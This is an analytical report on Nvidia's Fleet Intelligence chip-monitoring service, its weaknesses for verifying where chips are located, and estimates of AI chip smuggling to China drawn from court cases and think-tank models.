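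Nvidia (2026) released Fleet Intelligence on May 11, free to anyone who owns, operates or rents its data-centre chips. Two neoclouds, Lambda in the United States and IREN in Australia, had used it early and given feedback. Lambda's chief scientific officer, Chuan Li, said in the launch post that the service's alerts caught both active failures and early warning signs, though a supplier's launch post is unlikely to include complaints. According to Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*, companies that want the service must fill in a survey and an application, which Nvidia reviews.

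### What the software collects and what owners get from it

The owner installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent reads data from the machine, cannot change any settings, and sends what it reads to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the items, which fall into four groups:

- *identity*: the serial number and unique identifier of each GPU (graphics processing unit, Nvidia's name for its chips), and identifiers for the server;
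- *network*: the server's private and public internet addresses;
- *software*: the versions of the operating system, drivers and firmware;
- *condition*: temperature, power draw, clock speed, memory errors, faults on the links between chips, and how busy each chip is.

Most of what Fleet Intelligence reports has nothing to do with location, and this other information is why an honest owner might want the service. For example, a chip's memory corrects small errors, and a rising count of corrections often means the memory is wearing out. An operator who sees the count rising can replace the chip before it crashes a job running on thousands of others. A chip that runs too hot slows itself down, and customers notice the slow job, but the operator may not know about it. The service also flags idle machines, outdated software and known security flaws.

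A chip rented at $3 an hour all year would earn about $26,000. If monitoring kept it running even 1% more of the time, the owner would earn about $260 more a year for a few minutes' work per server. In the condition B + D + A > C + L + M, B is therefore positive and C is close to zero.

B is much smaller for an operator that already has good monitoring. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia already offered a free tool for diagnosing individual machines, though without a central dashboard. The largest cloud companies have engineers who build such dashboards. Fleet Intelligence should therefore appeal most to companies with thousands of chips and few staff to watch them. The two early users, both neoclouds, fit that description better than Amazon or Microsoft.

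Nvidia gives the service away but benefits from the data. It says it will gather anonymous data on faults across all its customers and use them to predict failures. The car insurer in the earlier section could afford discounts because only it saw its customers' driving. Nvidia is in a similar position, since no competitor will see how Nvidia's chips fail in other companies' data centres.

### How far a report can be trusted

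A location report is meant to establish that a particular chip exists and is in a particular place. Fleet Intelligence provides much better evidence of the chip's existence than of its location.

| Chip generation | Monitored | Can attest its identity and firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (such as the A100) and Ada Lovelace | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper (such as the H100) | Yes | No |
| Blackwell (such as the B300) | Yes | Yes |
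| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

For the two newest chip generations, the agent requests firmware measurements from the chip. The chip signs them with a key that traces back to Nvidia, and no one without the chip can produce the signature. A separate Nvidia service then compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs every day, or whenever the owner requests it.

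Older chips offer no such proof. Software on a machine the owner controls sends the chip's serial number to Nvidia, and an owner with administrator rights can alter what that software sends. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can check what it does, but anyone who wants to write an imitation can read it too.

Attestation does not show where a chip is. The list of collected data includes the server's public internet address but no separate field for location. An internet address usually indicates the country, but an operator in Shenzhen could appear to be in Malaysia by routing its traffic through a rented server in Kuala Lumpur. Signal timing would make that harder, because the detour adds delay and the chip could no longer prove that it was close to Kuala Lumpur. Nvidia's launch post in May did not mention the signal timing that a company official had described in December.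 TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) observes that Nvidia also did not explain how audits would check geography when it made the service compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

Later versions have reduced some weaknesses. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* for version 1.1 tells administrators to create "compute zones" for a data centre, state or country and assign machines to them by hand, so the location in a report was whatever the owner had typed. According to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation, the agent has set the zones automatically since version 1.4.1, but the notes don't explain how it decides which zone a machine is in. Since version 1.5, owners have been able to request an inventory report that Nvidia signs digitally, so that a government auditor can tell whether anyone edited it afterwards.

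A signed report covers only the machines in the inventory. A company that buys 1,000 chips, enrols 900 and sells 100 to a smuggler can obtain a genuine signed report on the 900. It can also delete a machine from its inventory. To find the missing chips, the auditor would have to compare the serial numbers in the report with sales records, many of which belong to server makers and distributors. The comparison also depends on accurate serial numbers, and the release notes list a bug, now fixed, that produced duplicates for one Blackwell product.

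The service records when each machine last made contact. Nvidia could therefore notice a chip that reported for a year and then stopped, which would be far more suspicious than one that never joined. Nvidia has not said whether it looks for such cases.

### Who sees the location

Bloomberg reported, in a story Infobae summarised in November, that the tool does not by default oblige customers to share their chips' location with Nvidia or the American government. An Nvidia spokesperson had said that regulators who wanted the data would ask the users directly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* also reported that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

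That assurance is hard to reconcile with the technical documentation unless "location" has a narrow meaning. The agent sends the server's public internet address to a service on Nvidia's computers, which keeps the data for a year unless the customer changes the setting. Nvidia can therefore guess the country of most enrolled machines. The assurance can only mean that Nvidia does not look at the address, or does not turn it into a location unless the customer asks. The customer has to trust Nvidia on this, which adds to L, the customer's loss of privacy.

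Nvidia may have had a legal reason to leave location data with its customers, since a seller that knows more about diversion faces more legal risk under the export rules. This is a guess based on the incentives, and Nvidia has not given this explanation.

Under the November 30 requirement, a foreign neocloud that could previously decline to keep a record of its chips' identity and location must have one ready. *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, in Business Standard, quotes Nvidia's press release as saying that customers will use the tool to verify "the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". The customer still runs the check, and BIS still has to request an audit. Some news reports went further than the release and described Nvidia itself doing the verifying.

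### Partner status as the reward

The first requirement applied only to companies seeking to become Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. According to Bloomberg's sources, Southeast Asian companies that want this status must now enrol in Fleet Intelligence. Partners also get other commercial help. Nvidia (2025) announced a marketplace where developers could rent chips from ten named partners, six of which (Firmus, Foxconn, Nebius, Nscale, SoftBank and Yotta) are based outside the United States.

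Nvidia did not say whether existing partners in the region had to enrol to keep their status, or whether it would extend the condition. Three weeks later, it extended the condition to all neoclouds outside the United States, including those not seeking partner status.

The wider requirement still leaves out many owners because it depends on what kind of company operates the chips and where that company is from. It does not cover an American neocloud with a data centre in Thailand, nor does it cover universities, telephone companies, ordinary businesses that own a few servers, or resellers. Nvidia has disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedure for neoclouds that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. The nearest precedent is Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that Nvidia stopped supplying in 2025 after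 someone prevented Nvidia's inspectors from opening certain boxes.

Shares in IREN and Nebius, two foreign neoclouds that the rule could affect, rose by about 9% after the announcement, according to *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* (Moran, 2026). The rise suggests that investors expected reporting to Nvidia to drive away few customers. However, one day's trading in two volatile shares is poor evidence of what reporting costs, and IREN had already been using the software voluntarily for months.

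### The other conditions Nvidia set in 2026

Location reporting was one of several conditions Nvidia attached to its chips during the year, and the others were probably harder on its customers.

The Business Times' *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown* relays a July report by the Financial Times that Nvidia had more than halved the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips. Nvidia drew up a "white list" of companies that had passed tougher checks, in which its staff visited data centres, verified contracts and interviewed the people who would use the chips. The Commerce Department provided oversight and political backing. These checks went much further than installing an agent, and companies that failed them lost their supply altogether.

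Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reported the second condition in November: operators must keep at least 51% of their computing business with customers outside China. Fleet Intelligence could not check this because a chip's location does not show who is renting it. The condition was also loose, because an operator with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s could rent the equivalent of 4,900 to Chinese companies, while the licence threshold in the November BIS rule is about 750.

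In late November, Nvidia told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping its servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with the new BIS rule, according to the Financial Times report in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Three people with knowledge of the matter said it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

The halt undercut the reward Nvidia had offered in the same region a few weeks earlier. Although preferred access to chips is valuable when other buyers have to wait, it is worth almost nothing when no server can leave the factory. A Malaysian company deciding in December whether to enrol would have to consider whether the halt will end and whether enrolled companies will then receive chips first. Nvidia has not publicly promised either. If it promised enrolled data centres the first chips after the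 halt, that would be the strongest incentive for location reporting anyone has yet offered.

### How many chips take part

By November 30, Fleet Intelligence covered "more than 100,000" data-centre GPUs, a company figure reported by CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* and others. Calculating a participation rate requires the number of eligible chips in use. Nvidia does not publish that number, but three rough denominators are possible.

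Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a speech in Washington in October 2025 that the company had shipped about 4 million Hopper GPUs over that generation's lifetime. He expected it to ship about 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, of which 6 million had already shipped. He counted each of these newer chips as two GPUs because each package holds two pieces of silicon. Owners normally count packages, so his figures come to 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025 and 10 million Blackwell and Rubin chips by the end of 2026.

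The third denominator comes from sales in Asia. According to CNA's report, Nvidia booked $104 billion in revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025. At about $68,750 a chip, the American price of a B300 in an eight-chip server, that would buy about 1.5 million chips.

| Denominator | Chips | Share that 100,000 represents |
|---|---|---|
| One year's sales through Singapore | 1.5 million | 6.6% |
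| Hopper, plus Blackwell to October 2025 | 7 million | 1.4% |
| Hopper, plus Blackwell and Rubin expected by the end of 2026 | 14 million | 0.7% |

The last row best fits the definition of a participation rate, since it covers nearly all the chips that could have enrolled by the time Nvidia gave its figure. It probably overstates the installed base a little, because some chips have broken or have not been installed yet. The Singapore figure is the weakest because Nvidia books some Taiwanese and Chinese revenue there, the revenue includes networking equipment, and the $68,750 includes the server maker's share. "More than 100,000" could also mean 180,000, though a company under this much pressure would presumably have given the highest figure it could defend. A fair estimate of the participation rate is about 1%, and the rate is very probably below 3%.

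The 100,000 figure matches the number of Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia says a single American government supercomputer, Solstice, is due to have. It also cannot include all of Nvidia's own machines, because the company's cloud fleet contains hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

The November requirement could raise coverage quickly. Nvidia announced in 2025 that Nscale, a British neocloud, would install 300,000 of its GPUs worldwide, and Nvidia has said that Sharon AI is deploying up to 68,000 in Australia. If both companies completed their plans and enrolled every chip, coverage would rise from 100,000 to nearly 470,000. That would still be only about 3% of the 14 million, and the new chips would belong to companies in Britain and Australia, where few people expect diversion.

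### Usefulness, supply or politics

Most of the first 100,000 chips probably joined because the service was useful. When Nvidia gave the figure, the only reported requirement was 24 days old and applied to companies in one region seeking a status they did not yet have, so published conditions cannot explain much of the total. Nvidia's sales staff may have encouraged large buyers privately, and some neoclouds may have enrolled early because they expected the rules to tighten. If usefulness was the main reason, a free tool reached about 1% of chips in a little over six months. Adoption of LoJack, the hidden car tracker, was also low, at 2% of American cars in its markets after five years.

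Political pressure explains the change from optional to required far better than anything about the product. The shortened buyer list followed the Super Micro case, the biggest American prosecution for chip smuggling, and the Financial Times attributed the shorter list to pressure from Washington. Bloomberg reported the Southeast Asian requirement the same week that senior House Republicans asked Huang for a briefing on Megaspeed, which American investigators suspect of smuggling. Huang resigned on November 12 after reports of his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and returned 11 days later after President Trump intervened, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. The wider requirement came on a Monday, the day before he answered questions from House committees in private and three days before he answered questions from the Senate Banking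 Committee in public.

The timing does not prove that the hearings caused the requirement. Nvidia had been demonstrating the location feature since 2025, and signed reports and automatic zones take months to build. The company may have planned to require the service all along and brought the date forward. The new BIS rule also gave it a commercial reason, because exporters must now show how foreign data centres check their customers. Location records do not contain that information, but they show that Nvidia does some checking. All these pressures arrived within the same three weeks, so nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

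Nvidia used preferred supply to pass the pressure on to its customers. It could refuse to sell to a cloud company in Jakarta that Congress could not reach. This arrangement works only while Nvidia is under pressure. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the pressure becomes a legal duty. If the Act fails and attention moves elsewhere, Nvidia will still have the requirement on paper but little reason to turn away a customer who ignores it.

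### What Huang told the Senate

On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Los Angeles Times, *'I need to be more careful'*, 2026). As recently as October, Nvidia had said the diversion found by officials and journalists was insignificant. Huang still denied that the company had knowingly diverted anything.

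According to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*, Huang said that Nvidia requires its direct customers to follow the export rules but sees very little of what happens after that. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying the chips had leaked "from our customers' customers' customer". He also named Fleet Intelligence as a tool Nvidia had introduced to help detect and prevent smuggling. A year earlier, the company had declined to say whether the tool would serve that purpose.

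The two halves of this testimony are in tension. A long supply chain makes chips hard to trace through paperwork, but a chip that reports its location can be found however many companies have owned it. Getting the last owner to install the agent is difficult because Nvidia has a contract with the first buyer but usually none with the fourth.

Nvidia has more influence over the middle of the supply chain than the testimony implied. When it told Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping to four countries, they passed the instruction on to their buyers within days. Nvidia could presumably tell the same companies to sell only to data centres that enrol, and could refuse repairs or software support for chips that never report. These measures would still miss a buyer who enrols a server for a month, switches off the agent and sells the machine, unless someone follows up when a chip stops reporting.

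Lawmakers doubted that Nvidia had tried very hard. After hearing from its general counsel, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the company had probably had the controls of a video game chip company (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had successfully lobbied to keep export provisions out of the previous year's defence bill (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Her charge fits the theory of voluntary agreements, in which a company that can defeat a law by lobbying has little need to pre-empt it by acting first.

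### The chip makers' case against tracking

Chip makers have made three main objections to tracking, and Fleet Intelligence bears on each of them.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, raised the security objection in August 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, he argued that a control built into a chip, such as a remote off switch, is a single weak point that attackers will eventually find, and that buyers will stop trusting American chips that contain one. His example was the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s whose built-in government access had exploitable flaws. He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

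Reber's argument is strong against kill switches but weak against location reporting. Fleet Intelligence cannot switch anything off, and its agent is open to inspection. But requiring it makes one of his conditions, the user's consent, harder to meet, because a neocloud that needs Nvidia's chips can hardly refuse. The Chip Security Act would not require kill switches either. According to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans to go further next year with a bill requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connects. Reber's objection would fully apply to that bill, and chip makers may reasonably fear that location reporting is the first step towards it.

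The industry association objected in March 2026 on grounds of feasibility. By then Nvidia, a member, had announced Fleet Intelligence and told Reuters that it could identify the country a chip was in. Foster, who says Nvidia's staff privately conceded that tracking was feasible, did not ask why the company had not adopted it voluntarily. The objection still has some force for older chips, which do not support attestation, and for chip makers with no comparable service.

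The third objection was about scale. In October Nvidia described the known diversion as tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has. It has also long argued that officials should identify suspicious buyers, because they can see intelligence that a company cannot. If diversion were that small, tracking millions of chips to find it would not be worthwhile. Huang's admission weakens this argument but does not settle it, because he gave no number. The previous section's estimate of more than 450,000 chips over two years would be several times the number Fleet Intelligence covers.

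Nvidia has to weigh these objections against the sales it could lose by doing nothing. The halt in shipments shows how large that loss could be if Washington decides that a region cannot be trusted, because Singapore accounted for $104 billion of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, even if some of those chips went elsewhere. A location record gives officials a reason to permit sales they might otherwise ban, which is worth far more to Nvidia than any fee it could charge for the service.

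### Other chip makers and customers who want to know

AMD and Intel are building their own services for monitoring large groups of AI chips, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, a Russian trade report from the time of Nvidia's launch. Neither is known to require customers to report location. This matters because Nvidia can make reporting a condition of supply only if buyers cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. A neocloud that dislikes reporting could in principle buy from AMD, but few will switch just to avoid it, because their customers' software is mostly written for Nvidia's chips. Smugglers' customers in China want Nvidia's chips for the same reason.

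Google has an easier task. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked its own AI chips and others across its data centres for security purposes. Google owns those chips and runs the buildings, so it gives up no privacy by tracking them and has no seller to persuade. This shows that tracking at scale is technically possible, but it is little evidence of what would induce one company to report to another.

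Some customers might pay for proof of location for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Hospitals, banks and governments often have to keep data within a certain country. Nvidia advertised its 2025 marketplace partly as a way for developers to comply with such rules by renting chips in specific regions. Start-ups such as Lucid Computing have offered to verify where AI chips are running, and they market this partly as a way to comply with data-residency rules.

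Today these customers usually get a promise in a contract. They can sue a provider that breaks it, which may be enough for most of them, and no published figures show that anyone pays extra for technical proof. Fleet Intelligence could make such proof almost free. A provider can already download a report signed by Nvidia and show it to a customer. Nvidia also offers the service to tenants, so a customer that rents whole machines could run the agent itself.

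That would give honest providers a commercial reason to report, independent of Congress. The incentive would be mainly in Europe and other places with strict data rules, where a provider's best customers want to know that the chips are nearby. A provider in Southeast Asia serving Chinese companies would find little demand for such proof and might lose business by offering it.

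## Which chip owners stay outside location reporting

No one has counted the chip owners who decline to report. Fleet Intelligence covers about 1% of Nvidia's recent chips, so nearly all owners are in this group. An export official would want to know how they divide by type of company, region and motive, and above all how many have something to hide. The best available evidence comes from court papers, trade records and press investigations, which cover smugglers who came under suspicion but contain almost nothing about owners who stay out for lawful reasons.

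### How many chips smugglers have diverted

The most quoted estimate of AI chip smuggling to China comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. These figures come from a simulation, not a count. CNAS took figures from press reports, repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain quantity (such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders), and recorded the spread of results.

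Others who cite the estimate tend to omit its range. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cited an estimated 140,000 chips, without the range, when it endorsed the Chip Security Act.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the estimate to the end of 2025 and put the total at about 466,000 chips over two years, with a range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. Those chips had the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, or 3% of the world's AI computing power. The American laboratory xAI had about as much at the time.

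Epoch AI used a list of public allegations covering about 157,000 chips and assumed that journalists and officials had detected between 10% and 80% of all diversion, most likely about a quarter. It based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The listed cases would imply about 196,000 diverted chips at an 80% detection rate and almost 1.6 million at 10%. Epoch AI also estimated the trade from the Chinese side by counting sellers, but it took much of that method from CNAS, so the agreement between the two organisations' estimates is weaker confirmation than it appears.

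The list is also top-heavy. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, supply 130,000 of the 157,000 chips, and no court has ruled on either.

### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and a manager in Taiwan told executives at an unnamed company in Southeast Asia which servers to order. According to prosecutors, that company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, with false documents naming it as the end user, and a logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors give a definite figure for only some of these shipments, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May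 2025.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). The company is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

The defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse. Delay-based location verification alone could not have distinguished the replicas from the real servers, because the real servers were supposed to be in storage, and neither a replica nor an unplugged server can sign a challenge. A reporting scheme would have exposed this buyer only if it had required each new server to come online by a deadline.

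### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, soon became a large importer of Nvidia hardware. According to a joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department on November 17, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company together. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the statement announced no charges.

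Six days later Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List, so they need a licence for any American export and will probably not get one, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state in the rule that diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

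The strongest public evidence is a gap in the counts of Megaspeed's Nvidia processors. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 of them up to November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, in storage, in transit or at a site nobody visited. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were diverted.

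Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that on-site inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*. That defence has weakened since BIS blacklisted the company. The Malaysian ministry said in November that Megaspeed's local subsidiary "has never been cleared", and it is working with customs officers to find out whether any chips left the country, as reported in The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Of the three, only Nvidia stood by the earlier finding, saying in early November that the claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*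 (2026).

Singapore police found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offences over the server declarations, but they are still investigating the company and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Singapore began its inquiry in February 2025 and learned that the United States was investigating the same company only when BIS arrived for its inspection in June.

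The Wall Street Journal reported, in a story carried by ETV Bharat (*Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed*, 2026), that Megaspeed joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in November 2023 after telling Nvidia that Alibaba was its main customer. Joining gave Megaspeed priority access to new chips, and some of the servers later went to a Shanghai company in breach of export controls, according to the report. Nvidia now offers the same priority access as a reward for location reporting. If the report is right, priority access helped a smuggler get more chips.

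Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). This is a voluntary location report, though a late one. It will mean little unless the lawyers compare the chips they find with the 136,000 that came in.

### Smaller cases

Singapore has also charged five people and six companies over servers sold through Aperia International. Prosecutors charged the fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, on November 12 (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). Two companies connected with Shi bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions for more than $100 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. Police allege that Aperia misled the suppliers, which included Dell, Super Micro and Asus, but do not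 claim that every server held Nvidia chips. Another defendant, Li Ming, also played a key role in Megaspeed, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, so the public cases may involve fewer separate networks than the number of names suggests.

The Wire China reports that, according to the plea agreement in the American case of Hao Global, the buyer, Hsu, initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million. Lenovo says it made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who falsified their identity and paperwork. Citing the same agreement, Epoch AI reports that 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China, about 1% of all the chips on its list.

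C4ADS (2026) used trade records instead of court papers. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, the price of about ten H100s. The total is only 0.5% of the Super Micro figure, but C4ADS could count only shipments whose documents named the chip. According to CNAS, sellers have told reporters that they relabel their shipments as tea or toys, and the count would miss those.

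### What the cases share

The chip counts in this table are Epoch AI's.

| Case | Buyer on paper | Route | Chips said to be diverted or missing | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Unnamed company in Southeast Asia | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | About 80,000 | Indictment; Liaw pleads not guilty |
| Megaspeed | Cloud company in Singapore | Malaysia, allegedly then Shanghai | About 50,000 | Criminal investigation; company denies it |
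| Aperia | Server companies in Singapore | Malaysia, then an undisclosed place | About 10,000 | Charges in Singapore |
| Hao Global | American company | Domestic purchase, then China | 1,776 | Plea agreement |

In each case except Megaspeed's, someone allegedly lied to a server maker about who the buyer was or where the servers were going. Epoch AI notes that every known diversion case involved middlemen. A location scheme would normally ask the buyer of record to report, but that buyer is the party under suspicion.

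Southeast Asia appears in three of the four cases, which may partly be because American investigators and trade researchers have concentrated on the region. The Hao Global case shows that a buyer inside the United States can play the same role, and neither Nvidia's November requirement nor the Chip Security Act would make such a buyer report. Nvidia's requirement would have covered Megaspeed, a foreign neocloud, but it doesn't cover a reseller such as Aperia. Whether it would have covered the unnamed company in the Super Micro case depends on what that company claimed to be.

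CNAS's simulation assumes two kinds of smuggler. One sets up shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and then vanish. The other runs a real cloud company in a third country, buys in bulk from a chip maker or server maker, and re-exports some of the chips. A shell company would presumably never enrol in a reporting scheme, while the cloud company could enrol the chips it kept and look respectable.

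### Owners with lawful reasons

Most owners who do not report are presumably honest, but no military user, sovereign cloud, large cloud company or small reseller seems to have published its reasons for staying out. The public objections come from sellers and governments. In July 2025, for example, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the trade group TechNet urged a House committee to reconsider "burdensome" tracking requirements that might not achieve their purpose, as Transformer reported. The owners' reasons given below are inferred from their circumstances.

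Some military and intelligence sites cannot take part because they keep their computers off the public internet, so their chips cannot answer a landmark server or run an agent that sends data to Nvidia. Taking part would require a connection that their security rules forbid. An inspection by their own government, or a signed inventory, would suit them better.

A *sovereign cloud*, which a country sets up to keep its data under its own law, could connect to a location reporting service. But that would mean sending serial numbers, internet addresses and workload data to an American company, which is close to what its customers are paying to avoid. Its operator might accept a less detailed arrangement in which a national agency holds the records and tells BIS only that all the chips are still in the country.

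The largest cloud companies gain little from joining, because they already monitor their own chips. They also have the most to lose from disclosure, because competitors could use the number of chips at a site to see how much computing power the company is building and where. The signed statements that the Chip Security Act allows would suit them better.

Small resellers face a higher setup cost per chip. If setting up reporting takes an employee a day and costs $800, a company with 10,000 chips spends 8 cents per chip, while a shop with ten spends $80. The shop may also sell its chips within a month, still in their boxes, so it would have no running chips to report from.

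Buyers whose own government objects to location reporting also stay outside it. China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 over whether location features could act as backdoors that give the United States access to secure systems, according to TRT World. Nvidia denied that they could. The accusation is weak when applied to existing features, but Representative Foster's planned licence check makes the fear more reasonable for future ones.

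A company in China would find it hard to enrol its chips in location reporting while its regulator suspects the software. Many of those chips are legal. Epoch AI estimates that China has lawfully imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export controls. Together they have about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s. If Beijing admits the H200s now waiting in Hong Kong, the number of lawful chips in China that never report their location will rise further.

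Chip owners in Singapore can also lawfully refuse to tell an American agency where their chips are. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs stated in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to take them into account. Owners risk legal trouble only if they lie to a supplier or to customs.

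### What an inspector can infer from silence

The unravelling argument predicts that buyers and officials will treat silence as a bad sign, but silence means little while many honest owners are silent too. To see how nearly complete reporting has to be, take a million chips, of which smugglers have diverted 20,000, and assume that no diverted chip reports. The 2% share is a little below Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled computing power. The chance that a silent chip is a diverted one is then

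diverted chips ÷ (diverted chips + silent honest chips).

In a market of 1 million chips, honest owners hold 980,000 and dishonest owners, who don't report, hold 20,000. If honest owners report 10% of their chips, 882,000 of theirs remain unreported, and the chance that an unreported chip has a dishonest owner is 20,000 ÷ 902,000, or 2.2%. An inspector with no reporting data would put the chance at 2%.

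| Share of honest chips that report | Silent honest chips | All silent chips | Chance that a silent chip is a diverted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 970,200 | 990,200 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 882,000 | 902,000 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 490,000 | 510,000 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 98,000 | 118,000 | 17% |
| 99% | 9,800 | 29,800 | 67% |

The chance that a non-reporting chip has been diverted rises mostly when nearly all honest chips already report. Raising honest participation from 1% to 50% increases that chance by two percentage points, while raising it from 90% to 99% increases it by 50. The chance passes one half only when about 98% of honest chips report, because diverted chips then outnumber the honest chips that don't report.

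The chance that a non-reporting chip was smuggled also depends on how common smuggling is. If smugglers had diverted 0.5% of chips, Nvidia's upper limit for recent court cases, the chance would be 5% if 90% of the other chips reported their location and 33% if 99% did. If smugglers had diverted 3%, the chances would be 24% and 76%.

In practice, participation among honest owners may never reach 99%, since some of their chips are always in crates, under repair or behind a misconfigured firewall. If that is true of 3% of their chips, 29,400 will be silent even when every honest owner is willing to report, and the chance that a silent chip has a dishonest owner will not rise above about 40%. A chip that has been silent for a week is probably being moved or repaired, but few honest owners would leave one unused for a year, so an official could learn more by looking only at chips that have been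 silent for a long time.

Looking at a smaller group also helps. Suppose (the figures are invented) that new cloud companies and resellers in Southeast Asia hold 50,000 of the million chips, and that 10,000 of those have been diverted. If 90% of the other 40,000 report, 4,000 do not, and the chance that a non-reporting chip has been diverted is 10,000 ÷ 14,000, or 71%. That is higher than the chance with 99% participation worldwide, and it requires only 36,000 chips to report.

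This supports starting with the riskiest buyers, as Nvidia did in Southeast Asia. But smugglers can also learn from the announcement which buyers are monitored and shift their purchases, just as Mexican car thieves moved to the next state. If Malaysian cloud companies are monitored, a smuggler can order through a company in an unmonitored country, or in the United States, as Hao Global did.

### How participation can rise while smuggling continues

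Suppose smugglers hold 20,000 of a million chips. If honest owners report 99% of their chips and smugglers report none, the participation rate is 97%. A chip maker could fairly announce that rate as a success, but the smugglers would still have all 20,000 chips. The rate measures how honest owners behave, and missing reports affect smuggling only if someone responds to them by inspecting the buyer or cutting off its supply.

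The reporting rate appears to rise from 97% to 99% if an official divides the number of reporting chips by the number known to be running in data centres. This calculation leaves out the 20,000 diverted chips, because nobody knows where they are. The only safe denominator is the number of chips sold, taken from the chip maker's list of serial numbers.

Location reporting doesn't leave smugglers short of untracked chips to buy until it covers nearly all chips with honest owners. When it covers 90% of those chips, 98,000 remain untracked, almost five times as many as smugglers already have.

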